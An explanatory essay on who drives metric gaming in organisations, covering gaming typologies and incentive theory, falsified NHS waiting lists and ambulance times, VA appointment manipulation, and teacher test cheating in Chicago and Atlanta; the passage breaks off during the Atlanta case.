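# Who drives metric gaming in organisations: senior leaders or frontline staff

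## What metric gaming is and how to tell who started it

Metric gaming is acting to improve a figure without improving what it should measure. A call centre that must answer the phone within thirty seconds can lower its reported answering time by hiring more people, or its staff can game the figure by picking up and putting each caller straight on hold.

Governments, companies and regulators make decisions using figures such as hospital waiting times, exam results, sales, profits, injury rates and, lately, the safety test results that AI developers publish. When an organisation is found to have reported meeting a target it had missed, people argue about who was responsible. Some blame senior leaders, the executives and board members who set targets, pay and penalties for the whole organisation, while others blame frontline staff, such as clerks, teachers, sales staff and test engineers, who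 do the measured work or record it. Between them are middle managers, who receive targets from above and pass them down.

Misreporting is narrower than gaming and means recording or publishing a figure that is false or that misleads by omission. The call-centre trick need not involve misreporting, since staff did pick up in time. It becomes misreporting if a supervisor edits the call log, or if the company advertises its answering time and leaves out the minutes on hold. Radnor (2008), in *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, also separates measurement from reporting in her typology of gaming by public bodies. The distinction matters for blame because a leader can knowingly tolerate a lot of distorted effort without ever wanting anyone to falsify a record.

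### The standard forms

Much of the vocabulary for metric gaming comes from studies of Soviet planning. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English public health care, takes three forms of gaming from that literature.

Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's output. A factory director who expects to stay in post then has a reason not to exceed the target by much. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's 1958 remark that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

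Threshold effects arise when many units face the same target. Units below it feel pressure to improve, those well above it can slacken, and results cluster near the target. A planner who ties each unit's target to its own past results, to stop strong units from slackening, also strengthens the ratchet effect. Returning to a single target weakens that effect but brings back the clustering.

Output distortion means hitting the target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. In Soviet factories, that was usually quality. In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) used documents and interviews with high-level officials to identify all three forms of gaming in the target system that Tony Blair's government introduced across British public services in 1998.

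The crudest form of gaming is falsifying data. The unit misses the target, and someone changes the record or exploits a loose definition to hide the miss. If staff rewrite near misses as passes, the results show bunching, with too many just on the passing side of the target and too few just on the failing side. Auditors can look for this pattern.

These forms differ in who can carry them out. Only a manager can hold back a whole factory's output to keep next year's target low. Anyone with access to the record can make a false entry, so this is the form that a junior employee could plausibly have carried out alone, and that a senior employee can most easily claim a junior one carried out alone.

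Bevan and Hood describe four situations in which a hospital would report to a ministry that it had met its targets. The hospital may be doing well at everything. It may be doing well at the measured work by neglecting the rest. Its figures may be accurate while its conduct defeats the purpose of the target. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the miss. The ministry cannot tell from the report which of these is true unless it already knows something about the people who sent it.

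### Saints, honest triers, reactive gamers and rational maniacs

For that reason Bevan and Hood sort providers by motive, into four types.

"Saints" may not share all the goals of the centre, but they volunteer their own failures. In 2000 St George's Healthcare NHS Trust twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it suspended the work before the government could withdraw its status. "Honest triers" broadly share the goals and neither advertise their failures nor fiddle the data. In the 1990s, for example, the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery unit. "Reactive gamers" also broadly share the goals, but they game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies met the target by refusing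 to book appointments further ahead. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals, and they manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. An example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and who seemed able to stop when he had good reason to think he was under suspicion.

Honest triers and reactive gamers want much the same things but behave differently when a target puts them under pressure. Bevan and Hood argue that honest triers can turn into reactive gamers, and they name the process after Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. An honest unit publishes its true figure beside its rivals' flattering ones, is punished for looking worse, and games the next year. If they are right, leaders can fill an organisation with gamers without hiring anyone dishonest or giving an improper order.

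Bevan and Hood give a "not-proven" verdict on whether honest providers were in the majority in English health care, because nobody had audited the data systematically. But they think it unsafe to assume that targets left the mix of types unchanged, and the scattered studies they collected found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of units. Three of the four examples in their scheme are whole organisations, and the fourth is a man who was not responding to a target, so calling a hospital a reactive gamer doesn't identify who inside it did the gaming.

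### Why paying for one task starves another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a formal theory of output distortion. It models an employer (the "principal") who hires a worker (the "agent") to do several things, only some of which are measurable. The running example is teaching, where test scores capture basic skills but not curiosity or the ability to write and speak well.

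The argument goes like this. The teacher has a limited amount of attention and spends it where it brings the best return. Paying for test scores raises the return on drilling basic skills. The return on everything else stays where it was, so attention moves towards the drill. The employer cannot fix this by paying for curiosity as well, because there is no measure of it to pay on. The only remaining way to protect the unmeasured task is to pay less for the measured one. So the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. (The result softens if the two tasks help each other along. Where teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, rewarding test scores does less harm and may do good.)

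Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hiring a builder can measure whether the job is finished on time but not the builder's care or courtesy, and without any care the job is worthless. Any bonus for speed then draws all of the builder's effort away from care, so the homeowner does best to pay a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that a worker will willingly do a certain amount without a bonus, so someone who thinks staff do nothing unless paid by results will not accept the conclusion.

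Nobody in this model lies. The teacher who drills for the test is responding to a contract that someone else wrote, so under this theory responsibility for lawful distortion lies higher up, with whoever set the reward. The theory explains falsification less well. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an agent who can manipulate the measure itself, and conclude that the employer should then set rewards that balance the waste from manipulation against the honest work the rewards encourage. The designer ought therefore to foresee cheating, but this does not explain why one teacher cheats and a colleague on identical pay does not. The same article mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to a statewide test to her geography students to improve her own performance rating, an incentive that other teachers presumably shared.

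### Directed, pressured and independent misreporting

Misreporting is directed when a superior tells staff to falsify a figure. It is pressured when nobody orders falsification, but superiors set targets and penalties that make it likely and ignore the warnings. It is independent when staff falsify a figure for their own reasons, without orders or pressure from above.

The Greenville teacher could belong under any of these. To tell which, we need to know not only that she wanted a better rating, but also what would have happened to her if her rating had been poor, whether anyone had hinted that she should game the metric, and whether the school had heard about it.

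In *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?*, Pinto, Leana and Pil make a related distinction based on who benefits from the wrongdoing and whether people act together or separately. In a "corrupt organization", a group, typically top management, acts in concert for the organisation's benefit, directly or through subordinates. In an "organization of corrupt individuals", many people each act for themselves, usually at the organisation's expense, until corruption is widespread enough to characterise the organisation. Their example is a police department where corruption among individual officers has become endemic. Directed misreporting usually fits the first description, and widespread independent misreporting the second. Pressured misreporting fits neither very well, because each clerk falsifies separately, to keep a job, but the organisation benefits from the better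 figure. This may be partly why people argue about such cases for so long.

### An invented example: the manager and the clerk

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. By the same reasoning, someone who is indifferent to risk and has no better use for the time will misreport when B > p × F, where B is the gain, p the chance of detection and F the penalty.

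In an invented case, the manager of a parcel depot receives a bonus of 5,000 if the depot reports 95 per cent of deliveries on time. The true figure is 91 per cent. The manager can alter the record personally, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty of 40,000 if caught.

- The expected penalty is 0.1 × 40,000 = 4,000. The manager comes out 1,000 ahead by cheating.
- If the company doubles its checks, so that p = 0.2, the expected penalty is 8,000 and cheating loses 3,000. Doubling the penalty instead would do exactly the same. (Becker shows that equal percentage changes in p and F deter a risk-neutral offender equally; for people who enjoy risk, p matters more.)

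If the manager instead pressures a clerk to change the record, and only the clerk can be penalised, the manager's expected penalty is zero at any value of p. The manager gains 5,000 if the clerk gives in and loses nothing if the clerk refuses.

The clerk has no bonus at stake and would never alter the record unprompted, because doing so carries an expected penalty of 4,000 and no gain. But if the manager can make refusal cost the clerk 6,000 in lost shifts, giving in is cheaper. Doubling the checks adds deterrence only for the clerk, who has the least to gain. It raises the clerk's expected penalty to 8,000, so the clerk refuses unless the manager can threaten a larger loss.

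An investigator who checks the depot's computer will find the clerk's login beside the false entry. The login correctly shows who made the entry, but that person is not the cause. This calculation of incentives leaves out conscience, since some clerks would refuse whatever they stood to gain or lose, and others would pad the figures without being prompted.

### How investigations go wrong in both directions

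Blame can fall on people more junior than those responsible. Junior staff leave traces in the records and are easier to dismiss, whereas Bevan and Hood remark that summarily sacking public managers can be difficult. Senior managers under investigation often begin by denying knowledge and try to scapegoat those directly involved, according to the literature that Pinto and colleagues review, and some firms arrange their structures and processes to protect senior managers from blame.

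Laboratory evidence suggests that onlookers go along with this. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let subjects choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice, and let participants punish. Delegating shifted responsibility away from the delegator, which could be a strong motive to delegate. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, extended the design to go-betweens who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People who acted selfishly through such a go-between were punished less and earned more than those who acted directly, and the go-between was punished more than when the other player chose directly. These games involve dividing money rather than falsifying records, but the go-between's position is close to the clerk's.

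Senior leaders can also get too much of the blame. An enforcement agency has reasons to prefer a senior defendant, since convicting one executive probably deters more people, and certainly attracts more notice, than convicting a dozen clerks. Junior employees are useful as witnesses, and a clerk who can trade testimony for leniency has a reason to remember a vague hint as an order. This argument rests on incentives, not on measurements of how often such bias occurs. Scholars also lean towards implicating executives. Pinto and colleagues note that more recent writers treat top management's involvement as integral to corporate corruption, partly for the practical reason that executives so often deny it. That is a convention for defining the subject, so it isn't evidence that the executives in any particular case were involved.

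### Four questions to ask of each case

Given all this, four questions are worth asking of any false figure.

- Who altered it? This is usually the easiest to answer, from logins, handwriting or erased answers, and as the depot shows it may settle very little.
- Who gained, and how much? Pinto and colleagues count the organisation as the main beneficiary even where individuals collect bonuses. To find out who started the misreporting one has to follow the gain down to particular people, and to count an avoided sacking as a gain along with a bonus.
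- Who knew? Ignored warnings are what separate pressured from independent misreporting. Ignorance can also be deliberate. Bevan and Hood write of a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye, in which the centre avoids looking for gaming that might spoil its own good news. Soviet supervisors shared an interest in the same indicators as the factories they oversaw, and connived. So it helps to ask who was in a position to check and chose not to.
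- What changed when the incentive or the manager changed? If a manager leaves, the pay scheme stays and the false entries stop, suspicion falls on the manager. If the company dismisses the staff and their replacements start doing the same thing under the same targets, it falls on the targets. Pinto and colleagues make such a relapse one of their signs that corruption has become a property of the organisation: firing the people involved will probably not end it unless someone also corrects the processes that let it spread. The trouble is that after a scandal organisations tend to replace the manager, drop the target and send in auditors all at once, and then nobody can say which of the three did the work.

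## Hospital waiting times in England and the US veterans' health service

A hospital waiting time is the gap between two dates. The hospital's own staff usually enter both, and they can change one in a few seconds without changing how long the patient waits. In England and in the US veterans' health service, governments tied managers' careers to waiting-time targets. Auditors later found false entries on a large scale in both places, but had much less success in finding out who had wanted them.

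### Star ratings and the threat to chief executives

Public bodies called trusts run the hospitals and ambulance services of England's National Health Service (NHS). Between 2001 and 2005 the government gave trusts a yearly score of zero to three stars. The score drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but a small group of "key targets", mostly about waiting times, mattered most. A trust that did badly enough on those got no stars, however well it did on the rest. An ambulance service got no stars if it reached fewer than 65 per cent of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes, against a target of 75 per cent.

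Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe the consequences of star ratings for hospitals and their chief executives. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper named nine more chief executives across two pages. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

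The shame also affected frontline staff. Nurses at one hospital with no stars asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they went out in uniform. Frontline staff therefore had their own reason to want better figures, though that alone is not a reason to falsify them.

### Nine trusts with altered lists

Many of the false waiting lists are older than star ratings, so the ratings cannot explain them. In December 2001, the year of the first ratings, the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, published an inquiry into nine trusts that had "inappropriately" adjusted their lists. A minister's table in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, dates the earliest case to 1996, and most had ended before 2001. These trusts were hiding breaches of an earlier rule that nobody should wait more than 18 months for treatment.

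A common method was to "suspend" patients. A trust could take people off the active list if they were unable to come in, and the official count then left them out. According to BBC News' *Thousands hit by waiting list 'fiddles'* (2002), one hospital routinely booked patients' operations for when it knew they would be on holiday, then suspended them when they could not attend.

According to Bevan and Hood's summary of the audit, the adjustments affected nearly 6,000 patient records and continued for about three years or more at three trusts. In some cases junior staff were following an established but incorrect procedure, while other cases looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts identified the problem themselves, and the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure.

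BBC News' *Hospitals respond to 'fiddling' report* (2001) went through the trusts one by one.

| Trust | Known scale | People involved, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Guy's and St Thomas' | At least 50 patients | "Relatively junior" staff. The board disciplined nobody and accepted corporate responsibility |
| Barts and the London | 22 waits over 18 months, total unknown | A junior manager, whom the trust did not discipline |
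| University College London | 5 records | A departmental manager who admitted changing four. He resigned and found other NHS work |
| Redbridge | Up to 300 patients | A general manager. He resigned at the trust's request and worked for a health authority |
| Plymouth | About 250 suspensions | Two people, who resigned with compensation. The NHS later re-employed both |
| Stoke Mandeville | Total not given | Three people, whom the trust suspended. Two then retired or resigned |
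| South Warwickshire | Up to 2,000 patients | The chief executive, who resigned with £22,500. The NHS later re-employed him |
| Surrey and Sussex | 1,800 patients | The inquiry did not state who was directly responsible. The chief executive had already left |
| Salford Royal | Nearly 1,400 patients | Still under investigation in December 2001 |

The Guy's and Barts trusts both declined to punish junior staff, and Barts called the problem "an organisational and systemic failure". That may well have been fair, but it was also convenient, because a board that blames the system has less need to establish whether anyone senior asked junior staff to game the figures.

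At Stoke Mandeville, auditors found 131 breaches of the 18-month limit, none of which the trust had reported to the regional office at the time. They concluded that individuals had misrepresented the position to the chief executive and the board. The trade magazine HSJ reported that the trust still suspended its acting chief executive, along with two other senior managers, and that the inquiry was likely to examine why the trust had no systems to give its leaders adequate information. A suspension alone therefore does not show whether a leader deceived the public or was deceived by managers.

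The NHS's handling of the nine trusts, and of a tenth at Bath, suppressed some of the evidence about who was to blame. According to BBC News, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee complained that the NHS had often failed to find and remove those responsible, or had let them resign with a payment or a new NHS job. The severance deals cost £260,000, and many contained "gagging clauses" that the NHS had already banned. A departing manager is best placed to say where the instruction came from, but cannot do so after signing such a clause. The National Audit Office recommended stronger instructions against the clauses and independent, external teams for future inquiries.

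### Spot checks, and the South Manchester inquiry

The Department of Health then asked the Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, to make spot checks. Its auditors visited 41 trusts between June and November 2002. They found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at another three.

The 19 matter to the argument as much as the three do. A spokeswoman for health managers called most of the inaccuracies "more a case of cock-up rather than conspiracy" in Public Finance's *NHS managers fear waiting list witch-hunts* (2003), and blamed antiquated computers and confusing targets. She had an interest in saying so, but the auditors' findings partly supported her explanation. Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003) reported that they had identified computer problems as a possible cause of error at over half the sites.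 Honest mistakes should lengthen recorded waits as well as shorten them, so checking the direction of the errors is one way to test such an explanation. When the National Audit Office examined waiting-time records again some years later, it found both under-recording and over-recording.

South Manchester University Hospitals was one of the three deliberate cases, and the regional health authority commissioned an external inquiry into it. Laurance (2003) reports in *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets* that the inquiry found the trust had failed, over five years, to declare 261 patients who had waited longer than 18 months. If the trust had recorded them properly, they would have been offered earlier treatment elsewhere. The investigators held the former chief executive and her former deputy responsible, and described a former finance director and one unnamed junior employee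 as peripherally involved.

According to BBC News' *Waiting list fiddles* (2003), managers including the chief executive and the head of IT admitted knowing about the manipulation, while the inquiry found that the chairman and the non-executive directors had not known. The former chief executive said she had known about the adjustments for some months and had not acted at once because she thought they did not affect patient care. She called that a big mistake, but said the investigation was so flawed that she had not had a fair hearing, and denied any "deliberate attempt to mislead", Public Finance reported.

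This is the firmest English finding against senior leaders, because it includes an admission of knowing about the manipulation. It is less clear who started the practice, which went back to 1996 or 1997, since an executive who learned of it and let it continue did not necessarily begin it. Some of it does look like management's work. In 2001 someone decided to move 400 patients at once from the active list to a list of planned admissions, which the waiting figures excluded. A clerk is unlikely to have done that unprompted, though the press accounts do not name who made the decision.

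By March 2003 the other two trusts had suspended four people, including three directors at Scarborough, though a suspension does not establish wrongdoing. BBC News' *Q&A* (2003) reports that East and North Hertfordshire offered patients appointments at short notice and sent those who could not come to the back of the queue, and that auditors had confirmed only three individual cases. That July, a minister told Parliament that disciplinary action was still going on across the three trusts (Hansard, 2003).

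### Ambulances and emergency departments

Ambulance services reported against the 8-minute target for calls that might be immediately life-threatening. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found that one service had "corrected" times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. Its inspectors reanalysed the data for the whole of England and found signs of the same thing in about a third of ambulance trusts, where response times bunched just inside the limit. Bevan and Hamblin, who report the findings, say the inspectors' explanation for the first service was that targets had created a culture in which staff felt under pressure to record the "right" answer. Hamblin had worked on the reanalysis.

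Other accusations were less well supported. Staff at many ambulance trusts alleged that control rooms reclassified urgent calls as non-urgent after an ambulance had arrived late, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. One service's data looked very odd, with a spike at every minute, because it rounded the times it entered by hand.

Patient surveys provide a check on the official figures for the four-hour target in hospital emergency departments. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially dealt with 90 per cent of patients in under four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported being dealt with in that time. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent, compared with 77 per cent reported by patients.

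Bad memory alone can't easily explain a gap of about 20 points, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone entered a false time. The National Audit Office found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, on systems that were sometimes over ten years old. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The hospital would leave out this delay, which a patient would naturally count. Bevan and Hood also list hospitals that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring waiting times.

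Some of the worst harm came from gaming that did not involve falsifying records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

### Did the centre choose not to look?

Bevan and Hood note that trusts supplied much of the data the government used to rate them, and that most of the evidence of gaming came to light by chance. They write that a suspicious reader could see the lack of systematic audit as the government playing the "Nelson's eye" game, or turning a blind eye to gaming.

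In its defence, the government had commissioned the spot checks itself, and it promised in Hansard to treat deliberate distortion as gross misconduct and never to re-employ offenders as NHS managers. Money was also an obstacle. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reported that when MPs called in July 2003 for independent validation of targets across government, the National Audit Office said the work would be impossible within its budget.

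Those answers are less convincing for ambulances. In 2002 MPs heard evidence about loose definitions and clocks that started at different moments, and the inspectors reported on "corrected" times in 2003. A government review of the service in 2005 neither clarified what counted as a life-threatening call nor proposed any scrutiny to counter gaming. The following year whistle-blowers at one trust went to the NHS counter-fraud service, and an audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. It seems fair to conclude that the centre knew of the problem by then and did too little about it. None of this evidence establishes whether it preferred not to know.

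In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan answers no and defends the regime that he had criticised with Hood. He argues that before star ratings, the government rewarded failure by giving extra money to hospitals with long waiting lists. Waits fell once it began to penalise failure. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported as waiting over 12 months for admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

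England's trusts reported their own figures and had reasons to exaggerate their performance. Inspectors calculated that the most dramatic "corrections" by ambulance services could have raised a service's performance by at most 6 per cent, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. For hospitals, the comparison with Scotland may make Scotland look better than it was, because Scotland left large numbers of waiting patients out of its published statistics. England also spent much more on health in these years, so the targets do not explain all of the improvement. The fall in waits was probably real in large part, although some of the people who reported it were cheating.

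### The 14-day goal and the Phoenix hospital

The Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and clinics for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It set a 14-day waiting-time goal for new appointments and wrote a 14-day goal into employees' performance contracts.

According to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, VA counted the wait from the "desired date", the day on which the patient or the doctor wanted the appointment to happen. Suppose a veteran rings on 1 March and wants to come in as soon as possible, and the first free slot is 20 April. The true wait is 50 days, but if the scheduler enters 20 April as the desired date, the system records a wait of zero.

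One scheduler in Austin, Texas, alleged that two colleagues had trained him to do this, which he called "zeroing out". He also said that honestly entering a wait of more than 14 days produced a report to management showing that VA was missing its goal, according to a summary of his complaint by the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog.

In early 2014 a whistle-blower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments at the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. The VA Office of Inspector General published its *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* that August. The whistle-blower gave investigators no list of names, but they found 40 patients who had died while on the official electronic waiting list. They examined the records of 3,409 patients and identified 28 clinically significant delays in care, six of them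 involving patients who had died. They could not establish conclusively that delay had caused any death.

On the records themselves the findings were much firmer. About 1,400 veterans were on the official list for a primary care appointment. Investigators found over 3,500 more who were waiting and were not on it, many of them on unofficial lists. They also interviewed 79 employees who worked on scheduling:

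- Thirty said they had used the wrong desired date, which produced a false wait of zero days.
- Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of over 14 days, or had received instructions to fix them, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date.
- Twenty-eight said they had printed out patients' details or received such printouts, and staff described keeping them in their desks for days or sometimes weeks before entering the patient in the system.

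The middle group does not show who was behind the gaming, because it includes both people who acted alone and people who obeyed an order.

The investigators found that Phoenix executives and senior clinical staff knew about the unofficial lists and their subordinates' improper scheduling practices. The director of the regional network above Phoenix had reported twice, in January 2012 and May 2013, that the hospital was breaching scheduling policy. Meanwhile, the Phoenix director was promoting better access to primary care as her "Wildly Important Goal". The investigators found that the improvements she claimed for 2013 were inaccurate or unsupported.

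The Inspector General also looked beyond Phoenix, and by August 2014 had opened investigations at 93 sites, paying particular attention to whether managers had ordered the falsification. Investigators confirmed that manipulation was prevalent across the system. They had substantiated an order from management at one facility, where schedulers cancelled and rebooked appointments to make waits look shorter. Most of the investigations were still running, so the true number may be higher.

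### The 2014 access audit

In May 2014 the VA secretary also ordered an audit of the department's own clinics. Audit teams interviewed 3,772 scheduling staff at 731 facilities, according to Nextgov's *VA Schedulers Failed to Fully Use Wait List Software Created in 2002* (2014). Thirteen per cent said "supervisors or others" had instructed them to enter a date different from the one the veteran had requested. Eight per cent said they used alternatives to the official waiting list. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2014) acknowledged that some schedulers had been pressured to make waiting times look better.

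The department also found at least one instance of the date instruction in 76 per cent of facilities. (It cannot mean 76 per cent of the 731, which would be 556 places, more than the number of people who reported an instruction. Perhaps it counted a hospital and its outlying clinics as one.)

The 13 per cent is the best available figure for directed misreporting at VA, but it is less certain than it looks. "Or others" could include fellow schedulers. FedScoop, reporting the audit's first phase, changed the phrase to "senior managers", a much more serious accusation. The Department of Veterans Affairs noted that a different date might sometimes be appropriate, and since the rules let a doctor set the desired date, a supervisor could sometimes have been right to correct the entry. The interviews also relied on what schedulers told their own employer. Some may have exaggerated an instruction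 to excuse themselves, and others may have kept quiet about one out of fear.

The department admitted that it had imposed the 14-day target without first working out what resources it required. Clinics did not have enough appointments, so the target was "simply not attainable". The department called this "an organizational leadership failure".

### The four questions in both systems

As far as anyone established, mostly junior staff and middle managers altered the entries in both countries. Knowing who gained would be more informative, but there are few records of that. English chief executives kept their jobs by avoiding a zero rating, but the lists at most of the nine trusts were altered before the ratings began, and nobody seems to have traced a payment or promotion to a false list.

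The VA included the waiting-time goal in performance contracts, and Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* repeats a report that hospitals received financial bonuses for seeing patients promptly. To show that a particular official profited, an investigator would have to match that person's appraisal and award to the false dates. Criminal investigators collected the 2012 and 2013 appraisals of nine VA managers for the Phoenix case (VA Office of Inspector General, 2017).

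Not every manager stood to gain from making waits look shorter than they were. According to a summary by the VA Office of Inspector General (2016), an analyst at the San Antonio hospital told investigators that she had never instructed anyone to manipulate a date, and that lying would not help a clinic because the data would then hide its shortage of appointments. She had a reason to deny manipulation, but her argument is sound for any manager whose budget depends on showing need. She also said that before 2009 San Antonio's schedulers had a problem with entering the first available date as the desired one, which could have been a bad habit that nobody ordered.

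Senior VA officials knew about the scheduling problems. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Veterans Health Administration’s Outpatient Scheduling Procedures* (2005) found that schedulers had used the wrong appointment type for 380 of 1,104 appointments. In April 2010 a senior official at headquarters sent a memorandum headed "Inappropriate Scheduling Practices". GAO called the reported waits unreliable. In May 2013 headquarters waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify compliance with scheduling policy. Targets were set from above and warnings were ignored for years, so pressured misreporting best describes what happened in Phoenix and probably in much of the system. The evidence doesn't show who in Phoenix first suggested a false date, or whether the director ever asked for one.

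In England, responsibility for the gaming differed from trust to trust. At South Manchester, the chief executive knew about it. At Stoke Mandeville, the auditors thought that managers had deceived the chief executive. The inquiry into Surrey and Sussex, where the case involved 1,800 patients, named nobody as directly responsible, so blaming either senior leaders or frontline staff there would be guesswork.

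Wiltshire's ambulance service is the closest thing to a test of what happens when the manager changes. The inspectors had found it among the worst offenders for "corrected" times. Bevan and Hamblin report that a later audit found control-room staff had manually changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership. So no single chief executive explains the practice. The star ratings don't fully explain it either, since the last of them covered the year to March 2005. The 8-minute target remained, as presumably did many of the control-room staff, so pressure from the target and entrenched local habit are both possible causes.

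After the Inspector General's interim report of May 2014, the acting VA secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. If the goal was the main cause of false desired dates, they should have become rarer afterwards. But the previous secretary had just resigned and investigators were opening cases at dozens of hospitals, so fear of being caught could explain any decline that summer just as easily.

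## Test scores altered by teachers and by school leaders

Altered exam answers are easier to detect than false appointment dates, which look just like true ones. Researchers can compare thousands of classrooms that took the same test, and can sometimes retest the pupils. In the American cases of Chicago, Atlanta and New York, this kind of evidence leads to different conclusions about who was behind the false scores.

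### Chicago: matching answers and gains that vanished

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating on tests taken in Chicago's public elementary schools from 1993 to 2000. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. They did not have the answer sheets, so they couldn't check for erasures or tell whether someone had changed answers after the test or read them out during it. Their term "teacher cheating" also covers cheating by administrators.

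They combined two signs. One is a jump in scores that doesn't last. Pupils who learned more from a good teacher should keep much of their gain the following year, but they learn nothing from answers that a teacher filled in for them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, followed the same pupils for another year, and calculated:

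(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.60, as a good teacher's class might, gets 0.90 + 0.16 = 1.06.

The other sign is odd answer patterns. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so they searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and other scores. They also checked how closely answers matched across the whole test, whether they matched much more closely on some questions than others, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

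Either sign can have an innocent cause, such as a teacher who spent months on fractions. Across most classrooms the two signs were only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with short-lived score jumps rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship in more ordinary classes to estimate how many such jumps would have occurred without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on the cutoff, they estimated that 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year.

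The estimate is probably too low. When the researchers altered real answer data, changing six answers for half the students in a class, they detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who had raised scores by the same amount, they wrongly flagged the class only 2 per cent of the time.

In spring 2002 the city let researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. Classes where the researchers suspected cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading on the official test, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain over the previous year shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary-looking answers had gained 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest.

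### How Chicago's cheating moved with the stakes

Little depended on the test until 1996, when Paul Vallas became chief executive of the school system. He put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached national norms in reading. If a school on probation failed to improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all the staff. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year.

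Jacob and Levitt estimated that each rule raised cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point in low-scoring classrooms, against an average rate of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not change significantly in high-scoring classrooms, where neither rule posed much risk. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during those years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

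This looks like misreporting under pressure, but the promotion rule makes that less certain. Cheating also rose with this rule, which threatened pupils with repeating a year but did not directly affect teachers' pay, so some teachers may have been protecting the children. Other details suggest that they were thinking of the school's results. Cheating teachers were less likely to alter answers for pupils whose scores did not count in the official results, and they cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, who were the most likely to raise a school above the probation threshold.

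It is also unclear how many of the culprits were teachers. Cheating was more likely in a class if it also occurred in other classes in the same school and subject, and Jacob and Levitt suggest that a principal, counsellor or test coordinator may sometimes have altered answers centrally. They had the opportunity, because staff "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. This gave anyone altering answers a legitimate reason to use an eraser. But teachers could also have copied one another, or reacted separately to the same threat. After the retests, the city began disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff.

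### Atlanta: 178 educators and a superintendent

In Atlanta, state investigators could ask staff who was behind the cheating. Georgia's governor, Sonny Perdue, appointed the investigators in August 2010, after a state agency commissioned a count of erasures on the 2009 state test. The testing company compared how often answers in each class were changed from wrong to right, and flagged classes more than three standard deviations from the state average. It flagged more than a fifth of classes at 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, but at only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia.

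*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, which the Governor's Special Investigators delivered in June 2011, drew on more than 2,100 interviews. The investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They identified 178 educators as involved, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed.

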